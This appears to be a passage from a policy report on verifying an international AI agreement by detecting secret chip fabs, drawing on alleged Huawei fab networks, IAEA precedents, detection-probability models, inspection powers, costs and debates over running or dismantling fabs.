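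Under a 2015 agreement, Iran let IAEA inspectors track centrifuges from production onward, with cameras in the workshops that made the parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began to withdraw the extra access. Around 2022 it ordered the cameras removed. By then, the IAEA had been unable to see their footage for more than a year.

IAEA inspectors kept regular access to Iran's declared enrichment plants and could see about 20,000 installed centrifuges there. They did not know how many more Iran had made, or where it kept them. The agency has told its member states that it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuge production and will not be able to restore it.

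The gap became more serious after the United States bombed Fordow and another enrichment plant, Natanz, in June 2025. A year later, in a briefing reported by Defense One (2026), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said that Iran had been able to make more centrifuges than it had installed at the two sites, and that there was "a real risk" that some were at a place the IAEA didn't know about. Nobody has shown that they are, but inspectors can't rule it out, and destroying the known plants didn't reduce the uncertainty.

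Lithography machines are in some ways easier to track than centrifuges, because they are far larger and the optics alone take skills that few companies have. But an enrichment plant needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, while a small fab needs only one or two immersion scanners, so a much smaller gap in the record could matter. If China's toolmakers made 20 scanners a year and inspectors arrived three years late, the inspectors would have to account for 60 machines from the makers' own paperwork, and missing two could leave enough for a small fab.

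## Informants, intelligence and chip teardowns

A secret fab would need people to run its machines, and any of them might tell outsiders about it. Its chips might also reach a laboratory that could work out who made them. An informant or a chip teardown could expose a fab too small to stand out in satellite images or suppliers' records.

### What workers could reveal

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Their report covers AI development and data centres, but the same methods could help find a fab. They consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple and ready to use, while some of the technical methods still need a lot of research. But they call the effectiveness of all three human methods unclear. How well whistleblowing works, for example,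 depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone will report a secret fab grows with the number of people who know about it. If each person has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the fab in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 39 per cent with 500 people but only 5 per cent with 50. Nobody has measured the actual chance per person, which would depend heavily on how well inspectors could protect informants and how severely the state punished them.

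Secret projects try to limit how many people know about them. Reuters reported that few people at Huawei knew the scope of the Chinese effort to build an EUV machine, and that the teams did not know what the others were doing. Employees on the chip teams often slept on site during the working week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had restricted access to phones. At least two people who knew about the project talked to reporters anyway, but the story came out months after the prototype was finished.

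It would be hard to hide from a fab's workers that they worked in a fab. They might not know that it was illegal, though, because they could assume that their government had declared it. If inspectors published a list of declared fabs, any worker could check.

Baker and colleagues suggest that interviews could expose a violation if people's accounts are inconsistent. Better lie detection might help too, but they warn that governments could abuse it. Inspectors can't interview the staff of a fab they haven't found, so they would have to start with people who might have dealt with it, such as suppliers' engineers or former colleagues of its staff.

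Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, break into computers and intercept communications without the suspected state's consent. But other countries find it hard to check what an agency says it knows, as Baker and colleagues note. An agency that had intercepted a call about a secret fab might keep quiet to protect its source. If it disclosed the call, the accused state could say the agency had invented it.

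### Recruiting scarce engineers

Few engineers have run an advanced production line or built the machines for one, so hiring them can leave traces. Reuters reviewed Chinese policy documents that offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. One of the institutes behind the EUV prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, joined an institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An analyst could have concluded from these signs that China was working hard on EUV, but not that a prototype existed in Shenzhen.

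Job records can also reveal links that companies do not advertise. In a story carried by Euronext, Reuters used corporate and recruitment records to show that Aishengna, the secretive maker of DUV machines, shares a Shanghai address with another toolmaker, Yuliangsheng.

Following individual engineers is harder. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track its former employees, and the EUV project favoured recent retirees. A state that already had advanced fabs could also staff a secret one without recruiting abroad. Inspectors could compare the staff lists of declared fabs from year to year and ask where the senior engineers had gone. Engineers change jobs for many reasons, so a group of departures would be a lead, not evidence of a violation.

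### Tracing a chip to its maker

A laboratory can often identify a chip's maker from the chip alone. Analysts remove the package, cut through the die and photograph its layers with an electron microscope. They measure the spacing of the transistors and wires, the size of the memory cells and the materials in each layer, then compare the results with chips of known origin. This works because even two companies' "7 nm" processes differ in many of these details.

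TechInsights took apart Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra phone and found no maker's markings on the outside of the memory packages. It still identified the flash storage as Chinese and the working memory as Korean.

A teardown can identify the process used to make a chip, but not how many chips the fab can make. Huawei's Kirin 9000s, a 7 nm phone processor, alarmed lawmakers in Washington because US export controls should have made such a chip extremely difficult to produce, according to Fortune (2024). Analysts could only speculate about whether China could make it on a large scale. A teardown also may not show which fab made the chip, because a secret fab that copied a declared fab's process would make nearly identical chips.

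Laboratories also need a chip to examine. Huawei sells its processors, so analysts can get them, but a secret programme could keep every chip in its own data centre. Even a successful teardown comes late. By the time TechInsights found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor, TSMC had made millions of these dies.

### The fabs allegedly run for Huawei

The best public evidence on how outsiders discover concealed chip projects concerns a group of Chinese firms that Huawei allegedly controls. Huawei denies operating such a network.

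PXW, a chipmaker in Shenzhen run by a former Huawei executive, was the first to attract attention. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was supporting PXW and was expected to buy most or all of its chips. The reporters relied on anonymous sources, public records and satellite photos, according to The Standard's *Huawei works way around ban*. eeNews Europe's *Report Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry* dates PXW's land purchase to December 2021, about ten months before the Bloomberg story.

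In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs through other companies. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (Wood, 2023) says the warning came in a presentation to members that Bloomberg obtained. *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (Deccan Herald, 2023) says that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, while Wood mentions only one under construction. The association said Huawei moved into chip production in 2022. Monitoring for new construction would have missed the plants that Huawei bought.

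The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Huawei was behind three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, where construction began in 2022. Its reporters used sources, satellite images and their own observations from nearby, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. Two of the plants, run by the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure, were finished in 2024. Accounts of the story differ on whether Huawei's own plant was running. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says it was at least a year from full operation, while heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says it had reportedly started up.

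Soon afterwards, the Korean outlet The Elec counted 11 fabs in the network, belonging to seven companies. The evidence came largely from industry insiders and factory employees, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*. Tsai and Li's figures do not quite add up, because they attribute nine fabs to three of the companies and three more to SwaySure, which already makes 12. They also list PXW among the firms reportedly able to make chips finer than 7 nm, whereas PXW makes older chips according to TrendForce's summary of the *Financial Times* story.

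The 11-fab claim returned in July 2026 with reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building a large memory plant in Shenzhen (Li 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). Its planned capacity is 140,000 wafers a month, according to *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*. The plant could ease Huawei's HBM shortage, but nobody has independently confirmed the plan. Many of the technical details come from a single account on X, according to Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*, so articles that repeat them add no evidence.

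| Project | First major public report | Main evidence | Time since the project began |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | October 2022 | Sources, public records, satellite photos | 10 months after the land purchase |
| Wider network | August 2023 | Leaked trade-group presentation | About a year |
| Guanlan plants | May 2025 | Sources, visits nearby, satellite images | About three years |
| New SwaySure memory plant | July 2026 | Unconfirmed industry reports | Unknown |
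| EUV prototype (a machine, not a fab) | December 2025 | People with knowledge of the project | About six years |

There is fairly strong evidence that Huawei has close ties to several of these companies. In December 2024, the United States put SwaySure and PXW under an especially strict category of its Entity List, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) treats such listings as the closest thing to official confirmation of the network. But a committee of officials can add a company by majority vote (Federal Register, 2024), so a listing is a government's judgement and not proof. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.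 Huawei's denial could still be literally true if it directs companies that the city of Shenzhen owns.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem about whether treaty inspectors could find a secret fab, because reporters had to discover who controlled the plants, which the companies hid much more than the plants themselves. Chinese state media reported SwaySure's state ownership in 2022, and the company publicly hired Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, according to EqualOcean. PXW's building was visible from space, and its land purchase was on record.

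The EUV laboratory is a better comparison because the state hid the project itself, and it stayed out of the press for about six years. Intelligence agencies may have learned of any of these projects before the public did.

### How inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites

Baker reviews the four states in which the IAEA looked into suspected secret nuclear sites that proved to be real: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The IAEA's routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four.

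Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it. An opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing the first two sites in Iran, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence alerted the IAEA first. Iran itself told the IAEA about the enrichment plant at Fordow, reportedly because it had discovered that Western agencies already knew.

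Iraq was the exception, because its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War led the UN Security Council to give inspectors far greater powers than usual. Before the war, Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA had written in 1983 that intelligence services would probably detect the construction of any significant undeclared facility, so Iraq's progress meant that both that assumption and the inspections had failed.

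Under its standard agreements, the IAEA can follow up a tip by asking a state to explain a suspicious site or purchase. Baker found that states struggle to invent good cover stories. For example, Syria said it had bought a material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Inspectors looking for a fab could similarly ask a company to explain why it had bought photoresist without any obvious use for it.

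Baker's review supports giving chip inspectors a way to receive intelligence. Three of the four discovered cases began with tips, but that share doesn't show how likely a tip is when a secret site exists, because the review can't include sites that nobody has found. If ten states had built secret sites and inspectors had found four, three of them through tips, the published record would look the same even though tips had worked in only 30 per cent of cases.

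The record has other limits. Nearly all the cases come from states without an Additional Protocol, so the IAEA had little power to search on its own. "Intelligence tip" describes who supplied the information, not how they got it, so a tip may have come from a satellite rather than an informant. A list of real sites also leaves out tips that were wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies mistakenly concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons. Chip inspectors would need to test a tip before anyone acted on it.

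### Detection over several years

Even a modest chance of detection each year adds up if a fab has to stay hidden for a long time. If the chance is 30 per cent a year, the fab has a 51 per cent chance of being detected within two years and a 76 per cent chance within four.

| Yearly chance of detection | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
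| 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | More than 99% |

A fab realistically takes about four years to build and get working well. At Guanlan, the SiCarrier and SwaySure plants took about two years to build, and TrendForce's account implies that Huawei's own plant took at least four years from the start of construction to full operation. Rapidus, which could buy its machines openly, was aiming for mass production five years after its launch. With a 30 per cent chance of detection each year, inspectors would probably catch a secret fab before it had made many chips. The small fab would need about another four years to make 500,000 H100-equivalents, and its chance of staying hidden for all eight years is about 6 per cent.

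The timing of detection matters as much as its overall probability. If inspectors find a fab in its second year, they may be able to stop it before it has made anything useful, but by its eighth year they must also find the chips it has already made.

Nobody knows the true yearly chance that a secret project is discovered. In the table of alleged Huawei projects, PXW, the Guanlan plants and the EUV prototype stayed out of the press for a combined total of about ten years. Three discoveries in ten years is very roughly 30 per cent a year, but this counts only projects that reporters found. If one more project has stayed hidden for ten years, the rate falls to three discoveries in 20 years, or 15 per cent a year.

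The calculation also assumes that every fab is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all secret fabs have a 60 per cent chance of discovery each year and the other half are so well hidden that they have none. The average chance in the first year is still 30 per cent, but inspectors would find only about 49 per cent of the fabs within four years, instead of 76 per cent. They would find most of the easier half in the first two years and would never find the other half.

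Even a well-resourced agency watching a known rival can take years to identify a violation. Baker reports that the United States took about five years after Russia began developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty to accuse it of a violation. The delay did little military harm, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. The same delay would matter more for a small fab, which could by then have been making chips for a year or more.

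### When one deception defeats several methods

Combining methods should improve the odds of detecting a secret fab. If satellites, suppliers' records and informants each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing one, and their failures were independent, all three would fail 12.5 per cent of the time, so the chance of detection would be 87.5 per cent.

That figure is misleading if a single deception can defeat all three. Let c be the chance that the state has such a deception, and let p be each method's overall chance of success. With k methods that fail independently whenever the deception is absent, the combined chance of detection is:

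P = (1 − c) · [1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))ᵏ]

Suppose c is 40 per cent. Each method still works half the time overall, so it works 83 per cent of the time when there is no such deception. But the combined chance of detection falls to about 60 per cent. Adding a fourth or fifth method with the same weakness would hardly help, because P can never exceed 1 − c.

The Shenzhen cases suggest how several detection methods could fail together. The official story that PXW and SwaySure were state-backed companies independent of Huawei offered an innocent explanation for their buildings, purchases and hiring. The EUV project's rules, which included isolating teams and restricting phones, would have hampered whistleblowers, interviewers and eavesdroppers. This is a reason to doubt that the three methods based on people are as independent as Baker and colleagues suggest.

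The same problem affects Baker's earlier claim of at least five layers of defence. If five layers were each 90 per cent reliable and failed independently, a violation would escape all of them only once in 100,000 attempts. Baker does not make that calculation, and rates only some of the layers that highly. But if a deception had a 5 per cent chance of defeating every layer, at least one attempt in 20 would succeed.

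Baker's five layers also cover the whole path of hidden chips, so fewer of them apply to the fab itself. They include at least two ways to catch chips on their way to an undeclared site, at least two ways to find the site where they are stored or used, and human sources. To find an undeclared fab, Baker lists national technical means, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections. The list for an undeclared data centre is almost the same. A challenge inspection needs an existing suspicion, which leaves about three kinds of evidence against a secret fab: remote monitoring, sales records and human sources. The layers that Baker considers most reliable, such as instruments on production lines and checks on registered chips, mainly protect declared sites.

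Baker is still right that several methods are better than one. Inspectors who miss a fab have a second chance to find its chips in a hidden data centre. A tip that narrows a search to a few sites makes satellite images far more useful. Bloomberg's reporters combined sources, public records and satellite photos to expose PXW's links to Huawei.

A new method is most useful when it does not share the weaknesses of the others. For example, if a state declared that an advanced fab made older chips, an engineer on the production line would know the declaration was false, even if all the outward signs matched it.

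## The watchdog's powers, its costs and the policy tradeoffs

A satellite image or an informant's tip is of little use unless somebody has the right to follow it up. As of late 2026, no international body has the right to enter a suspected fab, and national governments have only limited ways to check one abroad.

### What governments already check

The closest thing to a fab inspection today is a visit by US export-control officials to check that a machine sold abroad is where its buyer promised it would be. In China, they need the authorities' permission, and they have no reason to visit a fab whose machines all came from Chinese toolmakers. The US rule that requires foundries to vet their customers deals more directly with chip production, but it relies on paperwork that companies collect themselves.

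Other American rules apply to finished chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a set from January 2026, part of a plan to sell certain AI chips to China. Chipmakers have to identify their customers, make sure those customers identify theirs, and vouch for the security of the places where the chips will run. They must also send the chips to an independent laboratory to confirm they are no faster than reported. A secret fab that supplied only its own government would have no outside customers to identify or exports to test.

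*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three ways to strengthen export checks: site visits, video tours and estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Visits are the hardest to fool, but they take so much labour that the institute would reserve them for high-risk exports. All three methods are for checking chips that have already left the factory.

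Voluntary commitments on AI mostly concern models. According to Astral Codex Ten, American companies have an informal understanding that they will hold back their most powerful models until they can show the government good safeguards against hacking. This understanding doesn't help inspectors find a secret fab.

A watchdog for fabs would therefore need almost entirely new powers, though it could acquire them gradually. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered every nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Governments could similarly start with a register of fabs and lithography machines and add inspections later.

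### Who would do the inspecting

The most familiar proposal is a new international agency. Wasil (2024) notes in the Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that its supporters include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The agency would set safety standards and check how countries use advanced chips, much as the IAEA checks their use of uranium. Its main strength would be credibility, because a finding by scientists from many countries is harder to dismiss than an accusation by a rival.

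The draft by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and both governments would also run their own verification programmes. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI.

Countries could also inspect each other without an agency, as the two superpowers did under their missile treaties. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. This works well for two countries but becomes unwieldy for more, because n countries that all inspect one another have n(n − 1) pairings of inspector and host. Two countries have two pairings, and ten have 90. A fab in a ten-country agreement might have to admit nine foreign teams, each with its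 own engineers, so a shared agency would probably suit chipmakers better.

### The powers it would need

Any of these bodies would need states to declare their fabs and machines. Baker's outline would have fabs report their chips and chipmaking machines, and certain suppliers report the machines they make. Scher and colleagues give states 120 days to register their clusters of AI chips, then require an update every 90 days and two weeks' notice before any chip moves. They leave the equivalent rules for fabs to an unwritten annex. The same timetable would be reasonable for fabs, since a batch of wafers takes about 120 days to make.

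Inspectors looking for undeclared fabs would need the power to make challenge inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Operators could hardly remove a small fab's scanner and cleanroom in that time, especially under surveillance.

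The main weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each can veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, and the council can send them to any one country at most 20 times a year. If satellite and power data flagged 100 sites in a country, inspectors would need five years to visit them all. If one of those sites was a fab and inspectors picked sites at random, they would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching it in the first year.

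Intelligence would help inspectors choose which sites to inspect, and it prompted most of the IAEA's investigations of secret sites. The draft sets up a division to receive intelligence and protects whistleblowers, including with offers of asylum. But it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. If an engineer at a secret fab in either country contacted the body, its promise to protect the engineer's identity would conflict with its duty to share the report. Intelligence agencies would also worry that sharing information with the body could expose their sources.

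Finally, the agreement needs a rule for what happens when a state refuses access. A refusal is evidence of cheating, but how strong it is depends on how often honest states refuse:

P′ = P / (P + r · (1 − P))

P is the probability before the refusal that the site is a secret fab, P′ is the probability afterwards, and r is the share of innocent sites whose owners would also refuse. The formula assumes that a real secret fab would always refuse. If innocent sites refuse 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because some are military bases, a refusal raises a 1 per cent suspicion to only about 9 per cent, but raises a 47 per cent suspicion, the figure for a site that failed two independent tests, to about 90 per cent.

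The draft's article on challenge inspections sets no automatic penalty for refusing one. A sensible penalty would be to stop all sales of chipmaking machines and parts to the refusing country until it let inspectors in. This would hurt a cheater, but an honest state could end the ban within a day.

### Where such powers have failed

Wasil's main warning is that inspectors can establish a violation without being able to do much about it. The IAEA, for example, can't punish violators. When it found that Iran had broken its obligations, it reported the case to the UN Security Council. The resulting sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which was a success for inspection, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 after a change of president.

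The OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons, can launch a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, but this power did not solve the problem of enforcement. In 2021 the organisation suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban, but tougher measures failed at the Security Council, where Syria had the support of Russia, which has a veto. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote.

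These cases are discouraging for an agreement on chips because the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions and are among the countries best able to build a secret fab. Handing decisions to a council of those two countries would not help. Wasil still thinks an agency would be worthwhile for the information it provides, and expects compliance to rise and fall with international politics. On this view, an agreement that held for ten or twenty years would be a success if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

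### From sanctions to air strikes

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort it can recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A state that takes one of these actions must announce its targets and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

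There are precedents for both cyberattacks and military strikes. A cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks whatever a treaty said. Spelling out the threat in the treaty makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit the use of force.

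An attack on a secret fab could start a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the "escalatory nature" of these measures, but a government whose factory had just been bombed might break a promise not to retaliate. The governments most likely to own a secret fab have nuclear weapons. The evidence might also be wrong, as it was before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The draft makes this danger worse by making it procedurally easier to attack a fab than to inspect it. A state needs the council's consensus to inspect a suspected fab. But if it has credible evidence that the fab is part of an effort to build superintelligence, it may attack without asking the council, which reviews the action for compliance. It would be safer to let a single state demand an inspection but forbid any strike until inspectors had confirmed what the fab was or the host had refused to let them in.

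Other countries would also have time to try milder measures against a small fab. Even if it worked well from the start, it would need about ten months to make 100,000 H100-equivalents, and it would depend on foreign parts and chemicals throughout. Cutting off those supplies would be slower than an air strike but far less risky. The argument for force is stronger if the fab has been running for years, but by then most of the danger would come from the chips it had already made, which could be somewhere else.

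### What inspections would cost

Baker concludes that inspecting AI chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or a roughly similar amount, by which Baker means less than ten times as much.

| Measure | Nuclear inspections | AI chip inspections | Main assumptions for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | Roughly similar or fewer | 100 to 1,000 large data centres and a small number of advanced fabs |
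| Items examined a year | About 140,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion chips in the world and a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation |
| Share of world output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% | Checking one chip idles 100 chips for a day, and fabs never have to stop |

The fabs would account for a modest share of the visits. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. Visiting 80 fabs once a month would take 960 inspections a year, about a third as many as the IAEA does now. A hundred visits a year to investigate suspected secret fabs would add little to the total.

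The estimate of lost output is deliberately pessimistic in one respect, because it treats AI chips as producing all of the world economy's output. In a world economy of $110 trillion, the nuclear and AI figures come to roughly $2 billion and $7 billion a year. But Baker warns that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt fab production.

As a rough calculation, a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month finishes about 1,000 a day. If each wafer held 60 H100-sized dies and half of them worked, one day's production would be 30,000 chips, worth $600 million at $20,000 each. Closing the fab for two days a year, the average that Baker assumes for nuclear facilities, would hold back $1.2 billion of chips. A ten-day closure, about as long as stocktaking can take at a large nuclear plant, would hold back $6 billion, nearly as much as Baker's estimate for the whole world. Most fabs make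 cheaper products, so these figures are close to the worst case.

The lost production would be hard to make up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that chip manufacturing is becoming the tightest limit on how fast AI companies can expand. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle alone plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI. Counters on the machines would therefore be worth a great deal if they let inspectors avoid closing a fab for even one day.

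### How small a fab to declare

A low size limit for exempting fabs would leave cheaters less room. On the assumptions used earlier for a small 7 nm fab, each wafer yields about ten H100-equivalents. If fabs that started fewer than 1,000 wafers a month were exempt, a state could legally make almost 120,000 H100-equivalents a year in each one without telling anyone. With a limit of 100 wafers, it could still make almost 12,000. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and two wafers would yield enough chips for one.

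Astral Codex Ten makes the best case that such rules would be bearable. The United States requires factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax to register and accept inspections, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. Similar rules would move AI chipmaking from roughly the middle to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and might raise chip prices by a few per cent. They would also be easier to enforce than the medicine rules, because AI chips are made in fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

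That argument is weaker for small fabs, which are more numerous and often belong to universities or little-known manufacturers. A company like TSMC can hire a department to handle inspections, but a university laboratory may have only a few technicians. Astral Codex Ten says that the rules on medicines are already "extremely burdensome" for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Inspectors would also waste time on laboratories that could not make a useful number of AI chips in a century.

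Arms control treaties have often set limits according to what states could verify. The 1963 test ban exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons. For a limit on fabs, the number of wafers alone is a poor measure. A sensor factory may process thousands a month with features far too coarse for AI chips, while a university's electron beam can draw very fine features but takes months to finish a chip. A better measure is how much silicon a site can print with fine patterns, which depends mainly on whether it has an immersion DUV or EUV scanner.

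The best compromise is probably to require a short declaration from every chipmaking site, however small, but to inspect regularly only those with such a scanner or a new machine of similar speed. A university would fill in a form once a year, and inspectors could then rule out its cleanroom when looking for secret fabs. Any undeclared cleanroom found making chips would be a violation.

### Export controls and the tools they encourage

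Supporters of export controls want to keep advanced chipmaking in a few friendly countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends tighter American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage in managing the risks of automated AI research. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation. Controls can also help inspectors, who can check one company's records as long as a secret fab has to get its scanner from ASML.

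The drawback is that a country that can't buy machines has a strong reason to make its own. The consultancy Deloitte reports that China gets round the restrictions on EUV by printing fine patterns with DUV machines, which is much slower and more expensive. Speed and expense matter less to a secret state programme than to a company. Once China makes reliable immersion scanners, as it is now trying to do, ASML's records will no longer be enough.

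It is hard to say how much of this the controls have caused, since China would probably want its own toolmakers anyway. Smugglers have also evaded the controls on chips on a large scale, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Scanners are harder to smuggle than chips because they are large and need a lot of support, so controls on machines are more likely to hold for a while.

Export controls may be most valuable to an inspection regime as something to trade. Western governments could offer machines and servicing to countries that opened all their fabs and toolmaking factories to inspectors. This offer will lose its appeal as Chinese machines improve, which is a reason to make it early. To guard against a country that joins only to buy machines and then leaves, Scher and colleagues would require the council's consensus for each sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between members. But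 if the council refused too many sales, it would also give the buyer a reason to build its own machines.

### Running the fabs or dismantling them

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI research but keep the fabs running under inspection. With more computing power, developers could improve AI by building larger models whose reasoning people can read, and rely less on new algorithms that might be harder to control. A growing stock of declared chips would also make any hidden stock matter less.

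Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the best case against this. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take less than a day.

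Plan A would make the extra computing power easy to destroy. American data centres would go to Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones to Canada, within America's reach. Each country would also put its fabs in special zones where the other could destroy them, because a cheater with working fabs could soon replace any chips it lost.

Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Under Plan A, a country that caught the other cheating would have to attack despite that fear, destroying its rival's data centres and fabs while expecting to lose its own. By then, those sites and the robots built alongside them could make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would remove the hesitation but also people's last chance to notice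 a false alarm.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the supply chain instead. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making them, and disperse the teams who know how they work. If the agreement later failed, rebuilding everything might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new one. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. The reader also trusted governments more to control large physical objects than to control algorithms.

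A reply, apparently from one of Plan A's creators, said this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in a world full of AI chips, but if the world had dismantled its AI chips, the project could work on better algorithms for years and end up far ahead.

The small fab could make about 480,000 H100-equivalents in four years, ignoring failures. If the declared stock stayed at 200 million, the hidden chips would equal about 0.24 per cent of it. If the stock had grown a hundredfold, they would equal about 0.002 per cent. If governments had destroyed all but a million declared chips, they would equal nearly half.

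The reader who proposed dismantling was not worried about covert projects. The reader thought that spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of discovering one, that governments that had blown up their own machines would probably bomb it, and that most hidden chips would fail within about five years. But a secret fab could keep replacing the chips, so their short life is reassuring only if inspectors can find small fabs. Dismantling would help inspectors do this by removing the companies that sell scanners and parts, as long as it covered DUV as well as EUV machines. The reader listed only EUV machines, which a small 7 nm fab doesn't need. Destroying every immersion DUV machine would also deprive the world of many ordinary chips.

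Scher and colleagues chose to keep chips and fabs, with the fabs monitored, to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make an agreement easier to accept. Forethought leans towards banning new fabs and data centres while allowing algorithms to improve slowly. Its best argument is that governments could lift such a ban later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable fabs once they were built. A ban would also simplify inspection, since any new advanced fab would be a violation.

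Under Forethought's approach, better algorithms could leak to covert projects and reduce the number of chips they need. Forethought acknowledges this risk and suggests tighter security and algorithms that work only at very large scale or on particular hardware. If those measures failed, a small fab would become more dangerous every year. A freeze on new fabs therefore looks safest when combined with the research limits that Scher and colleagues propose, though those limits are probably the hardest part of their agreement to verify.

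### Access against secrecy and sovereignty

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves a state is keeping an agreement may also make the state less safe. The paper also notes that it is harder to prove that something isn't happening than that it is. A state can't prove that it has no secret fabs by showing inspectors around its declared ones.

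The case for intrusive access is that the alternatives work poorly on small fabs. Wasil and colleagues count fab inspections as a method that needs a state's cooperation. Satellites and spies don't, but a small fab looks much like other factories from outside. Inspections could also begin soon after an agreement, as Scher and Thiergart point out for data centres, whereas monitoring devices built into chips would take years to develop.

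Governments and companies have serious reasons to resist inspections. A rival could request one to learn how a competitor's fab works, and inspecting fabs that make chips for weapons or intelligence agencies could expose secrets. Neutral inspectors and sealed instruments would reduce these risks, but a company would still have to trust people it did not choose.

Inspectors need much less access to find a secret fab than to audit a declared one. At a declared fab, they have to count wafers, check records and track rejected dies. At a suspected site, they mainly need to know whether the building contains a chip production line, which they could tell from a brief look into its large rooms. The host could cover screens, papers and unrelated equipment first. A state might accept many such visits even if it refused detailed audits of its best fabs.

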